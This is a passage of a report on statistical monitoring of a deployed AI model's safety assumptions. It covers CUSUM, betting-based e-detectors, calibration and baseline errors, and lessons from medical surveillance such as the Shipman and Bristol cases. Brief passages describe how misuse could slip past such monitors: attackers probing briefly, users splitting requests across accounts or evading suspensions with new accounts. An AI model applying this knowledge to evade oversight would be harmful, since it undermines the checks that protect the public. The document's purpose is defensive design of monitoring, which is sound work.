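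They also propose a rule that lowers the threshold when several streams show evidence together. If three streams are high, each needs only a third of the usual likelihood ratio, which saves 1.1 nats. In return, the rule limits the expected share of reports that are false, not the number of false reports. They tested both rules on 100 simulated streams in which a change moved the average by half a standard deviation. The basic rule needed a likelihood ratio of 800,000, or 13.6 nats. Monitoring 100 streams instead of one accounts for 4.6 of those nats, which take 37 observations to collect at 0.125 nats per observation. The rule with the adjustable threshold found more of the true changes than a CUSUM procedure adjusted for the length of monitoring, and reported them sooner.

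Pooling evidence from all the streams into a single alarm can be faster still. But a pooled alarm doesn't identify which stream changed, and a release board needs to know which of its assumptions has failed.

### Gradual and temporary changes

The changes discussed so far have all been abrupt, but many that could invalidate a safety argument are gradual, as when a product slowly attracts a different kind of customer.

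*Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) describes such changes by a growth function, g(n), the average total evidence after n observations. For a jump, g(n) is n × I1. More generally, the shortest possible delay is about the time g(n) takes to reach ln A. Liang et al. developed their method partly to detect new waves of a pandemic, in which infections grow from a steady level.

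Suppose the expected number of flagged conversations per day starts at 10 and rises by 0.1 each day, doubling after 100 days. Each day's evidence grows with the square of the shift, so the first ten days together provide only about 0.2 nats, compared with 3.87 on the first day of a sudden doubling. Even a detector designed for exactly this drift would need about 37 days to collect the 8.2 nats required for one false alarm per ten years. A CUSUM tuned to a doubling would do worse. It treats a day with fewer than 14.4 flags as evidence against a change, and the expected number stays below that until about day 44.

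The delays of 37 days and 2 days measure different things, so the longer one is not necessarily worse. On day 37 the expected count is 13.7. If the safety argument can tolerate counts up to 15, the alarm comes about two weeks before the assumption fails. For a gradual change, the company should therefore decide at what level the argument would no longer hold and check whether the alarm is likely to come before then. A long delay is dangerous when the argument has no margin, because even a small drift is then enough to invalidate it.

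Temporary changes can be even harder to detect. Attackers might probe the assistant heavily for a week and then lose interest, after which the stream drifts back to its baseline. Liang and colleagues show that detection becomes extremely poor if the daily evidence shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the first day supplied 1 nat, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, reaching 8.2 nats would take more than five years. A detector that misses such a change in its first days will probably never catch it. This is another reason to keep a fixed daily limit alongside the CUSUM.

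### How far practice falls short of the bound

Itkin's study of hallucinations compares a calculated bound on detection delay with the delays of working detectors, which use 33 measurements for every token a model produces. Itkin estimated that these measurements provide about 3.5 nats of information per token for distinguishing invented text from faithful text. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, Lorden's bound is then ln 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. A second estimate of the information gave 1.6.

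The best detectors took an average of 11 to 13 tokens to detect a hallucination, about nine times the first estimate. That average excludes the 70% to 76% of hallucinations they missed. If each miss counts as a delay lasting until the end of the answer, the average rises to between 56 and 66 tokens. Hallucinations in this dataset last about 11 tokens on average, so even a successful alarm often comes after the hallucination has ended.

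The false-alarm rate allowed was also high. Answers averaged about 120 tokens, so one false alarm per 100 tokens means roughly one for every entirely faithful answer. Limiting false alarms to one in a hundred faithful answers would require a per-token rate about a hundred times lower.

Itkin traces most of the gap to the score used by the best detectors. The network compresses the 33 measurements into one score, which carries only 0.78 nats per token instead of 3.5. This alone raises the predicted delay from 1.3 to 5.9 tokens. The remaining factor of two arises because successive scores are strongly correlated, whereas the formula assumes they are independent. Rescaling the score made no difference. A further measurement, based on whether the model gave consistent answers when asked again, added 0.83 nats of new information, but the retrained detector was no faster.

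This evidence comes from one dataset, and it concerns tokens in an answer rather than days in a deployment. But a company could easily make the same mistake by calculating its delay from everything in its logs instead of from the score it monitors. The 3.87 nats for the flagged conversations avoid this mistake because they are calculated from the classifier's own counts, which already reflect its errors. However, if the same few users account for many of the flags, both the run length and the delay will be worse than the table shows.

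## What if the baseline is unknown or keeps moving?

The run lengths calculated so far assume that the company knows exactly how its data behave when nothing has changed. With live traffic it has only an estimate, and usage shifts with the calendar and with every product update. The company can use a detector whose guarantee needs fewer assumptions, or it can ignore changes that are too small to threaten the safety argument, but both usually slow detection.

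### Why the textbook guarantees fail

Suppose the true baseline is ten flagged conversations a day, but the company's ten days of records average nine. An error of one flag a day is typical for a record that short. If the company then builds a CUSUM to detect a rise from 9 to 18, with a threshold of 5.75, the average time between false alarms is about 400 days, instead of about 2,000 with the correct baseline. If the records average eleven instead, false alarms become rarer, but a real doubling adds only 2.9 nats a day to the CUSUM instead of 3.9. With a hundred days of records, the typical error shrinks to 0.3 flags a day, which can still reduce the average time between false alarms to about 1,300 days.

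Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, studied a CUSUM that should give a false alarm every 100 observations on average. When they estimated the baseline from past data, the actual run length (the number of observations before a false alarm) varied widely from one dataset to the next, and the effect was still substantial with 1,000 past observations. Adjusting the threshold until the run length is right on average makes the problem slightly worse, because a few very long run lengths dominate that average and the adjustment produces more short ones. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) also warns that estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even when the average run length goes up.

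Gandy and Kvaløy propose drawing many artificial records from the real one, measuring the error in the threshold calculated from each, and adding a margin that covers 90% of the errors. The company then has a 90% chance of getting the run length it wanted, but it will detect changes slightly later.

Estimating the usual variation as well as the average can make the run length even less accurate than estimating the average alone. *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data* (2017) cites a realistic example, from a book by Hawkins and Olwell, in which the true run length differed from the intended one by a factor of about a hundred. *CUSUM Average Run Length* (2019) describes "self-starting" charts, which don't need many hundreds of past readings and have exactly the run length of a chart with a known baseline. But a chart that estimates its baseline while running can include an early change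 in that baseline before detecting it.

Dependence between conversations, as when one user keeps rephrasing a request, is a larger problem. Suppose flags still average ten a day but come in groups of four, each from one user. Six such users on the same day are then enough to set off the alarm. This happens by chance on about 4% of days, so the time between false alarms falls from 2,000 days to about three weeks. Xie gives other reasons to expect dependence in language-model traffic: users adapt to earlier answers, and tools create feedback loops.

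The baseline can also vary with the calendar. If hobbyists make up more of the weekend traffic, Sundays need a different baseline from Tuesdays. Ten weeks of records contain only ten Sundays, so the typical error in the Sunday baseline is back to about one flag. A yearly cycle, such as university terms, is impossible to estimate for a product that has been on sale for six months.

### Detection as betting

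*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) presents detectors whose false-alarm guarantee does not need a full description of the baseline. An e-detector keeps a score that works like the wealth of a gambler who bets every day that something has changed. The terms of the bets prevent them from making money on average while nothing has changed, so a large score is evidence of a change.

For the flagged conversations, the company might assume only that the expected number of flags on any day is at most ten, whatever happened on earlier days. The gambler stakes a fraction λ of the money, and the stake earns a return of

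r = (flags − 10) / 10.

A day with 12 flags earns 20% on the stake, and a day with none loses all of it. If the gambler stakes a fraction λ of their money and the day's return on the stake is r, their money is multiplied by 1 + λr. Since r averages zero or less at baseline, the money cannot grow on average, whether the day's flags come from ten separate users or two persistent ones.

A gambler who started long before the change might have lost most of the money by the time it came. The company therefore adds a fresh dollar every morning. If M is the total, the daily update is

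M = (1 + M)(1 + λr),

where the M on the right is the previous day's total. This is the Shiryaev–Roberts update with a betting factor in place of the likelihood ratio. With half the money staked each day, the week from the CUSUM example looks like this.

| Day | Flags | 1 + λr | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 12 | 1.10 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 11 | 1.05 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.90 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 21 | 1.55 | 7.6 |
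| 6 | 19 | 1.45 | 12.4 |
| 7 | 17 | 1.35 | 18.1 |

The company raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate it will accept. The company puts in one dollar per day, and while nothing has changed, the expected value of M is at most the number of dollars put in. This holds even if the company stops on a day that depends on the data, such as the day of the first alarm. M is at least 1/α on that day, so the company must have put in at least 1/α dollars on average, which takes an average of at least 1/α days. A threshold of 314 therefore guarantees an average of at least 314 days between false alarms.

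If flags continue at 20 a day, M passes 314 on day 14. The CUSUM with the same guarantee raised its alarm on day 6. M takes eight days longer because it assumes less. A day with 21 flags is strong evidence if the conversations are independent, but much weaker if a handful of users could have produced all the flags.

Betting on each conversation separately restores the detection speed. With the right stake, a flagged conversation doubles the money and an unflagged one shrinks it by 0.1%, as in the CUSUM. The guarantee then requires each conversation's chance of a flag to stay at or below 0.1% regardless of earlier conversations, and a user who keeps rephrasing a request violates that condition. So the company has to decide how much dependence between conversations it wants protection from. It has more freedom in choosing the stake. An average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector,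 so the company can combine one that uses a small stake with one that uses a large stake.

Shin and colleagues tried the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, using the points difference in every regular-season game from 2010 to 2018. They set the baseline at an average of −1 or worse and assumed that no game ends with a margin above 80 points. They did not have to specify how results vary from game to game or season to season. They chose a threshold that guarantees at least 1,000 games (more than ten seasons) between false alarms. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team in 2014.

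### Learning what to look for

The limit of ten flags a day was assumed, but the company must often estimate the baseline average from a calibration set, a sample collected while the assumption being monitored still holds. Suppose its estimate from 30 days of data is 0.58 flags a day too low, a typical error for that much data. The gambler's money then grows by about 3% a day even though nothing has changed, and the expected total reaches 314 after about 80 days instead of 314 days.

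Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, proved that the intended run length is restored as the calibration set grows, but did not show how fast. They then simulated unchanged data with calibration sets of 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 observations. The average run length exceeded the intended one in every setting except a set of 10 with an intended run length of 10,000. False alarms were far rarer than the guarantee requires when the score was fixed in advance, which leaves room for calibration errors, but the margin was much smaller when the score was learned during monitoring. Zhou and colleagues chose sets of 30 for their experiments.

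Zhou's program is mainly meant to let a monitor change what it measures as data arrive. A company that only counts flagged conversations will miss a change that doesn't affect the flags, but measuring everything makes each particular change slower to detect. At every step, the program uses the observations so far to estimate when a change may have happened, and trains a classifier to tell earlier observations from later ones. It then bets that the next observation will resemble the later group. It can revise this bet any number of times without losing the guarantee, because it places each bet before the observation arrives and never uses the calibration set to choose one.

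Zhou and colleagues compared several such adaptive monitors. One used embeddings (lists of numbers representing the content of a text or image), and another used a small set of features extracted from them. A "concept" monitor had the language model GPT-4.1-mini propose yes-or-no questions about whatever seemed to be changing. An "ensemble" averaged the embedding and concept monitors. For comparison, they ran monitors with a fixed score, including one built from a written description of the true change.

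| Data | What changed | Fastest monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance, from 52% to 88% | Concept, then ensemble |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills, from 17% to 64% | Ensemble, then concept |
| Bird photographs | White crowns, from 30% to 95% | Ensemble, then concept |
| Clinical notes | An update to the AI that drafts them | Ensemble and embedding |

On the restaurant reviews, the concept monitor soon came to use questions such as whether the review mentions the atmosphere. It detected the change only slightly later than a detector that Zhou and colleagues had given the true direction of the change. The fixed monitor built from a written description was slow, so knowing what will change helps little if the score measures it poorly. For the white crowns, the language model sometimes proposed the opposite question, whether the bird has a dark head, which works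 just as well.

The clinical notes came from an AI scribe, a system that drafts the record of a patient's visit for the doctor to correct. The scribe's vendor updated its model for the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, on February 25, 2026, and disclosed little beyond the date. Zhou and colleagues compared drafts and doctors' edits for 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after. All the adaptive monitors detected the change much faster than the fixed ones. The embedding and ensemble monitors were probably the fastest because the update altered the structure of whole drafts. The concept monitor was slower but gave a usable description of the change. On average, its questions about unneeded material applied to 79% of notes before the update and 60% after. The hospital's AI team found this monitor more useful for deciding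 what to do next. Running it cost a median of $13.59 in model fees per stream of 250 notes.

This is good evidence that adaptive monitors are faster, but weaker evidence that their false-alarm rates would hold up in a hospital. The theory assumes independent observations, and the experiments largely met that assumption because Zhou and colleagues drew each stream from a pool of notes, reviews or photographs. Doing so removes most of the weekly cycles and repeat visits found in live data. They checked false alarms on unchanged reviews and photographs, but not on the clinical notes, and not for the concept monitor. Each clinical stream also began with 75 notes on which the monitors placed no bets, so a change in that period could have gone unnoticed. The concept monitor also depends on GPT-4.1-mini answering its questions in the same way throughout. If the provider replaced that model without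 notice, the change in its answers could trigger an alarm even if the data had not changed.

### Harmful and harmless changes

The scribe update was an improvement. Many of the rheumatologists reported better structure and less unnecessary information. A detector that responds to any change would still raise an alarm, and a company that ships improvements every few weeks would soon learn to ignore these alarms.

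*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) proposed raising an alarm only when a model's error rate has risen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. Before release, the company uses labelled examples to measure the error rate and calculate an upper bound on it. After release, it calculates a lower bound on the live error rate, using a method that stays valid however often it checks. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. In one simulation, 1,000 labelled examples put the upper bound about 2.5 percentage points above the measured rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the error rate would therefore have to rise by about 7.5 points before the company could expect an alarm, however much live data it had.

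They tested this on a network that reads handwritten digits, corrupting the images in several ways. Shifting the digit within the frame was the only corruption that consistently pushed the error rate past the tolerance, even though it looks like the mildest one to a person, so the visible size of a change is evidently a poor guide to its harm.

For an error rate that drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas's test uses the average error since monitoring began, which dilutes late changes. If the error rate is 5% for a year and then jumps to 15%, the average takes another year to reach 10%. They also describe a version that avoids this problem by starting a new test at every time step, as CUSUM does.

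A safety argument may already state the tolerance. If the biology assistant's argument holds for up to 15 flags a day, the company can bet against that number, with r = (flags − 15) / 15. It then needs no calibration set, and it needs no separate baseline for Sundays as long as the expected count stays at or below 15 on every day of the week. Detection is again slower. With all the money staked, a rise to 20 flags a day yields about 0.26 nats a day against a limit of 15, compared with 0.67 against a limit of 10. For most monitors attached to a safety argument, the delay seems acceptable because an alarm then means that the argument has failed, not just that traffic looks different.

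Measuring errors requires correct answers, which people usually have to supply. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) supplemented a small number of human labels by having a second model label additional cases, and used the human labels to correct that model's bias. The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the second model labels badly. In a test on a question-answering language model, the error rate passed the limit at step 280. With one human label and 15 model labels per step, the alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using the human labels alone, so the model labels helped but were far from replacing human ones.

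*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) avoids alarms over harmless changes in a different way. It starts from conformal test martingales, which rank how unusual each new case is among the calibration cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and a gambler betting on the ranks cannot expect to profit. Such a detector responds to any change, so Prinster and colleagues added weights. In their example, a model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If a hospital begins to see more young adults, whom the model handles well, the method gives more weight to the calibration patients who resemble them and raises no alarm. If the new patients are much older than those in the calibration set, or a new strain hits children unusually hard, reweighting cannot account for the results and the gambler's wealth grows. A second detector, which uses only the patients'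 characteristics, helps to tell these two cases apart because it responds to older patients but not to a new strain.

On three datasets with harmful changes, the weighted method needed about 115 to 190 observations to raise an alarm, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's test needed about 540 to 800. Both had at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm. Most of this advantage disappeared when both methods were instead set to an average run length of 20,000 observations. The delays were then 102 observations for the weighted method against 111 for the other test, 156 against 154, and 143 against 193. Prinster and colleagues later corrected their theory by adding the condition that a new case may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. Conversations in which users react to the last answer would not meet this condition.

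Unweighted conformal martingales can raise many alarms even when a model's errors haven't changed. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) altered a model's scores in three ways without changing any of its errors. A conformal martingale raised an alarm in 14%, 96% and 97% of runs, compared with 0.3% for their own monitor, which bets only on errors.

### When to reset the baseline

Dubey and Huo studied a service that answers questions from documents held on several servers. For each question, it returns a set of candidate answers, which counts as a miss if it leaves out the correct one. The operator sets a score threshold on labelled questions so that the miss rate averages at most 10%. When they replaced the service's language model with a smaller one and recalibrated on fresh questions, the miss rate averaged 9.9%. When they kept using the old model's scores to set the threshold,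 it rose to 16.4%.

The alarm would not reliably have caught that mistake. A threshold set on 100 questions is uncertain, so the monitor responds only to miss rates above a certified allowance, here .175, and the average miss rate of .164 was just below it. A company that knows it has swapped a model should therefore recalibrate at once rather than wait for the monitor.

Dubey and Huo require an operator who recalibrates to choose the new configuration before drawing fresh calibration data, because a configuration will look better than it is on data used to select it. Every attempt, including the discarded ones, must also count towards one overall allowance for error. If an operator recalibrates 100 times with an independent 5% chance of error each time, the chance that at least one calibration is wrong exceeds 99%.

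They also advise keeping the accumulated evidence when the calibration changes. In one simulation, the operator updated the system every 100 questions while the miss rate was four percentage points above the allowed rate. A monitor that kept its evidence across updates detected the problem in 99.9% of runs. Two monitors that restarted at each update, with their false-alarm limits adjusted to stay valid, detected it in 0.6% and 4.5% of runs, because 100 questions seldom contain enough misses to raise an alarm.

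It is reasonable for the company to reset the biology assistant's baseline when it knows what changed and when, has checked that the safety argument still holds at the new level, and has collected new data since the change. A run of alarms alone doesn't justify a reset. Constantly updating the baseline would avoid the false alarms that Helm and colleagues got from fixed limits, but they found that it misses drift that is slow enough, and they conjecture that every monitor has this trade-off.

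Suppose the company re-estimates its baseline every quarter while the number of flagged conversations rises by 10% a quarter. No single quarter's increase looks alarming, but the number more than doubles in two years. A second detector, testing whether the rate exceeds the fixed limit of 15 flags a day, would begin to accumulate evidence in the fifth quarter. The monitoring team can update the quarterly baseline without approval, but the limit of 15 is part of the safety argument, so only the release board should be able to raise it.

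## How well has sequential monitoring worked in medicine?

Hospitals, regulators and vaccine researchers have used sequential tests for about twenty years to monitor doctors and products after their approval. When statisticians ran the tests on old records, they found that the tests could have revealed two notorious failures years before anyone acted. But many alarms have had harmless causes, often a comparison of a doctor or vaccine with the wrong baseline.

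### Risk adjustment and the Bristol heart deaths

Between 1991 and 1995, babies who had open-heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary were about twice as likely to die as babies at other major English centres. Britain's heart surgeons had kept a national register of results since 1977, but its annual reports did not prevent the deaths. The Nuffield Trust (2017) explains that the register missed some deaths and did not adjust for how ill each unit's patients were. A hospital could therefore blame a high death rate on harder cases.

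Risk adjustment tests that excuse by giving each patient a separate baseline. Statisticians use past operations to predict a patient's chance of dying, p, from facts such as age and diagnosis, and score the result against the prediction. For a monitor that looks for a doubling in the odds of death, the formula in *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, comes to

evidence = ln(2 / (1 + p)) if the patient dies

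evidence = ln(1 / (1 + p)) if the patient survives.

A CUSUM adds up these scores patient by patient, never letting the total fall below zero. A death raises the total by 0.67 nats if the patient's risk of dying was 2%, and by 0.43 nats if it was 30%. Survival lowers it by 0.02 nats for the first patient and 0.26 for the second.

Suppose a unit takes only patients with a 30% risk of death, and 30 out of 100 die, as predicted. If the monitor gave every patient the national average risk, say 15%, those results would add up to 6.8 nats of evidence that the odds of death had doubled. That would be enough to set off the CUSUM with the lower threshold in the biology assistant example. With the correct risks, the results add up to −5.4 nats, which is evidence against a doubling.

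The biology assistant's company could adjust in the same way, by calculating the expected number of flagged conversations separately for virologists and for other customers. But it should adjust only for differences that the safety argument permits. The argument assumes that users are mostly researchers. If hobbyists produce more flags than researchers and the company adjusts for that, its monitor will stop responding to an influx of hobbyists, even though the influx could make that assumption false.

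Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied Wald's test with risk adjustment to Bristol's operations on children under one. With reasonable thresholds, the test could have raised an alarm after the 1991 register came out. The high death rate lasted until 1995. People in Bristol already had suspicions by 1991. According to the BRI Inquiry's *Final Report*, Dr Bolsin, an anaesthetist at the hospital, took concerns that autumn to another doctor, who promised to pass them on informally. An alarm then would have added little information, but it would have been harder to deal with informally.

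Spiegelhalter and colleagues also tested a team of adult heart surgeons in London and found no significant departure from the expected results. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* covered a larger set of 23,020 coronary bypass operations in Massachusetts from 2002 to 2007. A risk-adjusted test raised six alarms at three hospitals, out of 83 yearly results for individual hospitals. The state's own reports listed five cases of excess mortality at two hospitals. So the test raised few extra alarms in a setting where every hospital recorded the same outcome for the same operation.

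### Harold Shipman and eleven other doctors

Harold Shipman, a general practitioner (GP) near Manchester, murdered at least 215 patients before police arrested him in 1998. To find out when statistics could have exposed him, investigators counted the death certificates he had signed for people over 64 who died at home or at his practice, and compared the total with the number expected from other local GPs' rates. In a test for a doubling of the death rate, each actual death adds 0.693 nats of evidence and each expected death subtracts 1.

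Spiegelhalter (2024), in *Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter*, shows that in 1985 the total for women passed even a threshold with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm (13.8 nats). Forty deaths are enough to reach that threshold if fewer than 14 are expected. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, put the alarm at the end of 1985, thirteen years before Shipman's arrest. They count about 196 confirmed and probable victims after the alarm.

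Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues got an alarm for Shipman in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the source of the data and the doctors used for comparison. That twelve-year difference is far larger than any gain from choosing a better detector. The people who counted deaths at home already knew how Shipman had killed. In 1985 nobody had the figures, and Spiegelhalter and Best say that death rates for individual GPs had never been available in practice.

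The Shipman Inquiry commissioned a pilot to see whether routine monitoring was feasible. Aylin, Best and colleagues (2003), in *Following Shipman*, ran CUSUM charts for 1,009 GPs on data from 1993 to 1999. Age-adjusted death rates differed more than thirtyfold between doctors, so the team widened the limits to allow for differences it could not measure. At a threshold designed to detect an excess of two standard deviations, 33 doctors set off an alarm. At four standard deviations, 12 did, including Shipman. At that rate, monitoring all 27,000 or so GPs in England and Wales would have flagged about 290 other doctors over seven years.

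*An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) followed up five of the other eleven GPs. Their patients had died at 1.45 to 2.39 times the local rate, after adjustment for age and sex. Two experienced GPs read the notes of 153 patients whose death certificates the five had signed, and found no evidence of poor care. In 39 cases neither reviewer was sure about signing the certificate, mainly because the notes contained too little information. The most likely explanation for the high death rates was that the five GPs had many patients in nursing homes. Among the five, the share of deaths in nursing homes correlated almost perfectly with the excess death rate.

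These alarms had a harmless explanation, but they weren't due to chance. The patients did die more often, and the baseline didn't account for nursing homes. Stricter thresholds would have helped little, because a doctor who continues to treat many nursing-home patients will eventually cross any threshold. The alarm will also return if investigators reset the sum without correcting the baseline. Billett and colleagues say a nursing-home explanation should not automatically end the inquiry, because care in some homes is poor. They found the investigations slow and costly, even though these covered only five doctors for one year each.

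### Vaccines and the wrong baseline

A vaccine trial may be too small to reveal a rare side effect, so health agencies continue to count illnesses after approval. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project sponsored by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, does this with records from health plans. *Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events* describes how researchers used weekly data from eight plans to monitor a new meningococcal vaccine for teenagers.

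They could not know in advance how large a side effect to look for, so they used the maximised sequential probability ratio test, which Martin Kulldorff and colleagues set out in a 2011 paper. It calculates the evidence for whatever size of increase fits the data best. If c cases have occurred and the background rate predicts μ, then

evidence = c × ln(c / μ) − (c − μ)

when c is greater than μ, and zero otherwise. Fifteen cases against an expected ten give 1.1 nats, compared with 0.4 in a test for exactly a doubling. The maximised test needs a higher threshold in return, because it always picks the most favourable alternative. It can also react to a single early case. One case against an expected 0.01 gives 3.6 nats, which may be enough for an alarm, so some researchers require at least two or three cases.

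This test compares the number of seizures in vaccinated people with the number expected from people outside that group, rather than looking for a change point. It can therefore catch an assumption that was false on the day of approval. A detector that compares a product with its own past would usually miss this, because a vaccine that causes seizures does so from the first dose. The biology assistant's company could gain the same advantage by comparing its flagged conversations with those of a similar product.

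An outside baseline has to be right, though. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines* reports an alarm for seizures in American children aged two to four or five. The study found 72 seizures, with no fault in the data and no strong clustering in the days after vaccination. But the expected number came from 2020, when seizures were unusually rare. Rates were 1.7 to 1.9 times as high in 2019 and 2.2 to 2.4 times as high in 2022, so the alarm depended on the choice of baseline year.

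If the true background rate is twice the assumed one, a harmless vaccine looks as if it doubles the risk, and yields 3.9 nats of evidence of harm for every ten expected cases. Raising the threshold delays the false alarm but doesn't prevent it. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* measured the problem using negative controls, illnesses the vaccines are known not to cause. Comparisons with background rates wrongly flagged between 20% and 100% of them. Adjusting for age and sex helped, as did taking background rates from people who had just visited a doctor. Recalibrating on the negative controls reduced false alarms to the intended level, but the test then missed more real side effects.

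A company could also use negative controls by running the same detector on conversations about a subject unrelated to weapons, such as laboratory accounting. If the count for those conversations also doubled, a change in overall traffic or in the classifier would be a more likely cause than a rise in attempted misuse.

Short baselines have caused trouble in hospitals as well. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how the English health service required each hospital trust to cut its cases of MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, from its 2003–04 total. Taunton and Somerset had 37 cases the year before but only 23 in the baseline year. Because the baseline year was a lucky one, the trust's next counts of 40, 41 and 38 looked like failure against the target, although they were ordinary results. The count then dropped to 17.

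Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011) reviewed the Datalink's experience and report that some causes of false alarms were preventable and its researchers have corrected them, but that others are unavoidable in any such system. They stress data quality, the definition of each illness and the choice of comparison group. After an alarm, investigators check whether cases cluster at a particular time after vaccination, adjust for other differences between the groups and read patients' charts. The Datalink can also quickly supply up-to-date rates when someone elsewhere raises a concern about a vaccine. Leite (2018) reviewed 31 vaccine-monitoring systems and found that only 75% of studies addressed confounding, meaning differences between the groups that could explain the result.

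### Getting someone to act on an alarm

In a 2024 statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry into events at the Countess of Chester Hospital, Spiegelhalter warned that hospital units can seriously deceive themselves about emerging problems, so they should not decide for themselves whether to follow up an alarm.

England's new Maternity Outcomes Signal System (MOSS) does not leave that decision to them. It runs a CUSUM for each hospital on stillbirths, newborn deaths and serious brain injuries among babies born at term. *Witness Statement of Edile Mohammed Nur Murdoch* (Murdoch, 2024) explains that the thresholds are set to detect twice the national rate. According to NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025), an amber alert represents 95% confidence that the increase is real, and a red alert 99%. After any alert, the unit must carry out a safety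 check within eight working days and report its actions to regional and national teams.

Murdoch, who chairs the group behind MOSS, regards an alert as a reason to check a unit, not as evidence that it is unsafe. NHS England's *Annex 3*, a guide to the charts, also warns that resetting the sum after an alert does not mean that anyone has solved the problem.

Tests on old data gave mixed results. In East Kent, where an investigation later found poor maternity care, MOSS would have signalled from early 2016, well before the case that raised concerns in November 2017. It would also have signalled in 2011, but nobody investigated at the time, so it is unknown whether that alarm was false. At the Countess of Chester, MOSS would have given two alerts in 2015. Because MOSS leaves out premature babies, only one of the deaths for which prosecutors later charged a nurse appears to have contributed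 to those alerts. An alert might have brought investigators to the hospital at the right time, but largely because of other cases.

Monitoring can also stop. The Care Quality Commission, England's healthcare regulator, used to run a system that monitored more than 200,000 indicators for excess deaths. As Spiegelhalter understood it in 2024, the regulator had paused the system when the Covid pandemic began and never restarted it, and a similar system at Imperial College had closed. A safety argument that relies on a monitor therefore also depends on the monitor still running and on someone responding to its alarms.

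### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Hospitals now have to monitor both doctors and AI systems. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) attributes declining AI performance to changes in patients, treatment guidelines and data quality, among other causes. Yet many radiology systems have only limited monitoring, according to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*.

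A system that predicts illness is harder to monitor than a surgeon, because a correct prediction may lead doctors to prevent the illness. Suppose 40% of the patients a model flags would develop sepsis without extra treatment, and treatment prevents half of those cases. The hospital would then record sepsis in only 20% of flagged patients.

| Situation | Would develop sepsis untreated | Share of flagged patients treated | Recorded sepsis |
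|---|---|---|---|
| New model, cautious doctors | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Same model, trusting doctors | 40% | 80% | 24% |
| Worse model, cautious doctors | 27% | 20% | 24% |

As doctors come to trust the model, the recorded rate falls from 36% to 24%, and a detector would raise an alarm even though the model has not changed. It is more dangerous if the model deteriorates and doctors stop acting on its warnings, because the rate then stays at 24% and the detector raises no alarm. Retraining on these records would make the problem worse, because the new model would learn that patients whom doctors had saved were at low risk.

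Looking only at untreated patients does not solve the problem, because doctors tend not to act on a warning when the patient looks well. A hospital could hide the model's predictions for a small random group, which gives a fair comparison but may deny those patients a useful warning. It could also measure errors before treatment affects them, as the study of AI-drafted clinical notes did by using doctors' edits. Stanford HAI recommends a method that signals in real time when confidence in a result is low. This avoids waiting for the outcome, although a model can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

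Changing the definition of an outcome can also help. MOSS originally counted babies with brain injuries only if doctors had given them cooling, a standard treatment. Murdoch's group decided to count all babies with moderate or severe injuries, whether or not they were cooled, so that the choice of treatment could no longer affect the count.

The biology assistant has a similar problem if the company suspends accounts after a flagged conversation. Suppose each person seeking help with a weapon used to produce four flagged conversations, and now produces one before losing access. The number of people trying could then quadruple without changing the daily count of flagged conversations. Counting only each person's first attempt would avoid this, provided the company can recognise someone who returns with a new account.

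### Outcomes and denominators

Shipman could falsify a cause of death but could not hide the death, and he had signed many of the certificates that later revealed his crimes. The health service also knew roughly how many patients each GP had, so it could calculate a death rate. The biology assistant's company knows how many conversations it sampled, but its classifier misses some attempts, and any harm may happen elsewhere and much later. Users can also split a request between accounts or take part of it to another company's model.

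Medicine also has many comparable units. A maternity unit can be compared with more than a hundred others that record the same events, but only a few companies develop frontier AI, and they may define a flagged conversation differently.

By sampling 10,000 conversations a day, the company can gather evidence much faster than vaccine monitors can. Vaccine monitoring that uses background rates took one or two months to become sensitive enough for a vaccine with quick uptake, such as influenza, and up to nine months for vaccines with slower uptake.

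Murdoch's group chose outcomes that poor care often causes and known medical conditions seldom do, that clinicians define consistently, and that hospitals already report nationally. In an AI deployment, flagged conversations would be easy to collect but would meet the other criteria less well. A student's innocent question can trigger a flag, and a classifier update can change which conversations are flagged.

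## Which assumptions can be observed well enough to monitor?

A company can monitor an assumption if something it measures would change soon after the assumption failed. The assumption that the biology assistant's filter runs on every request is easy to monitor, because the log shows which requests have a filter result. Assumptions about attackers' skill are hard to monitor, because most of what attackers do leaves no trace in the company's records. Most assumptions fall in between, and for these the choice of measurement often matters more than the choice of detector.

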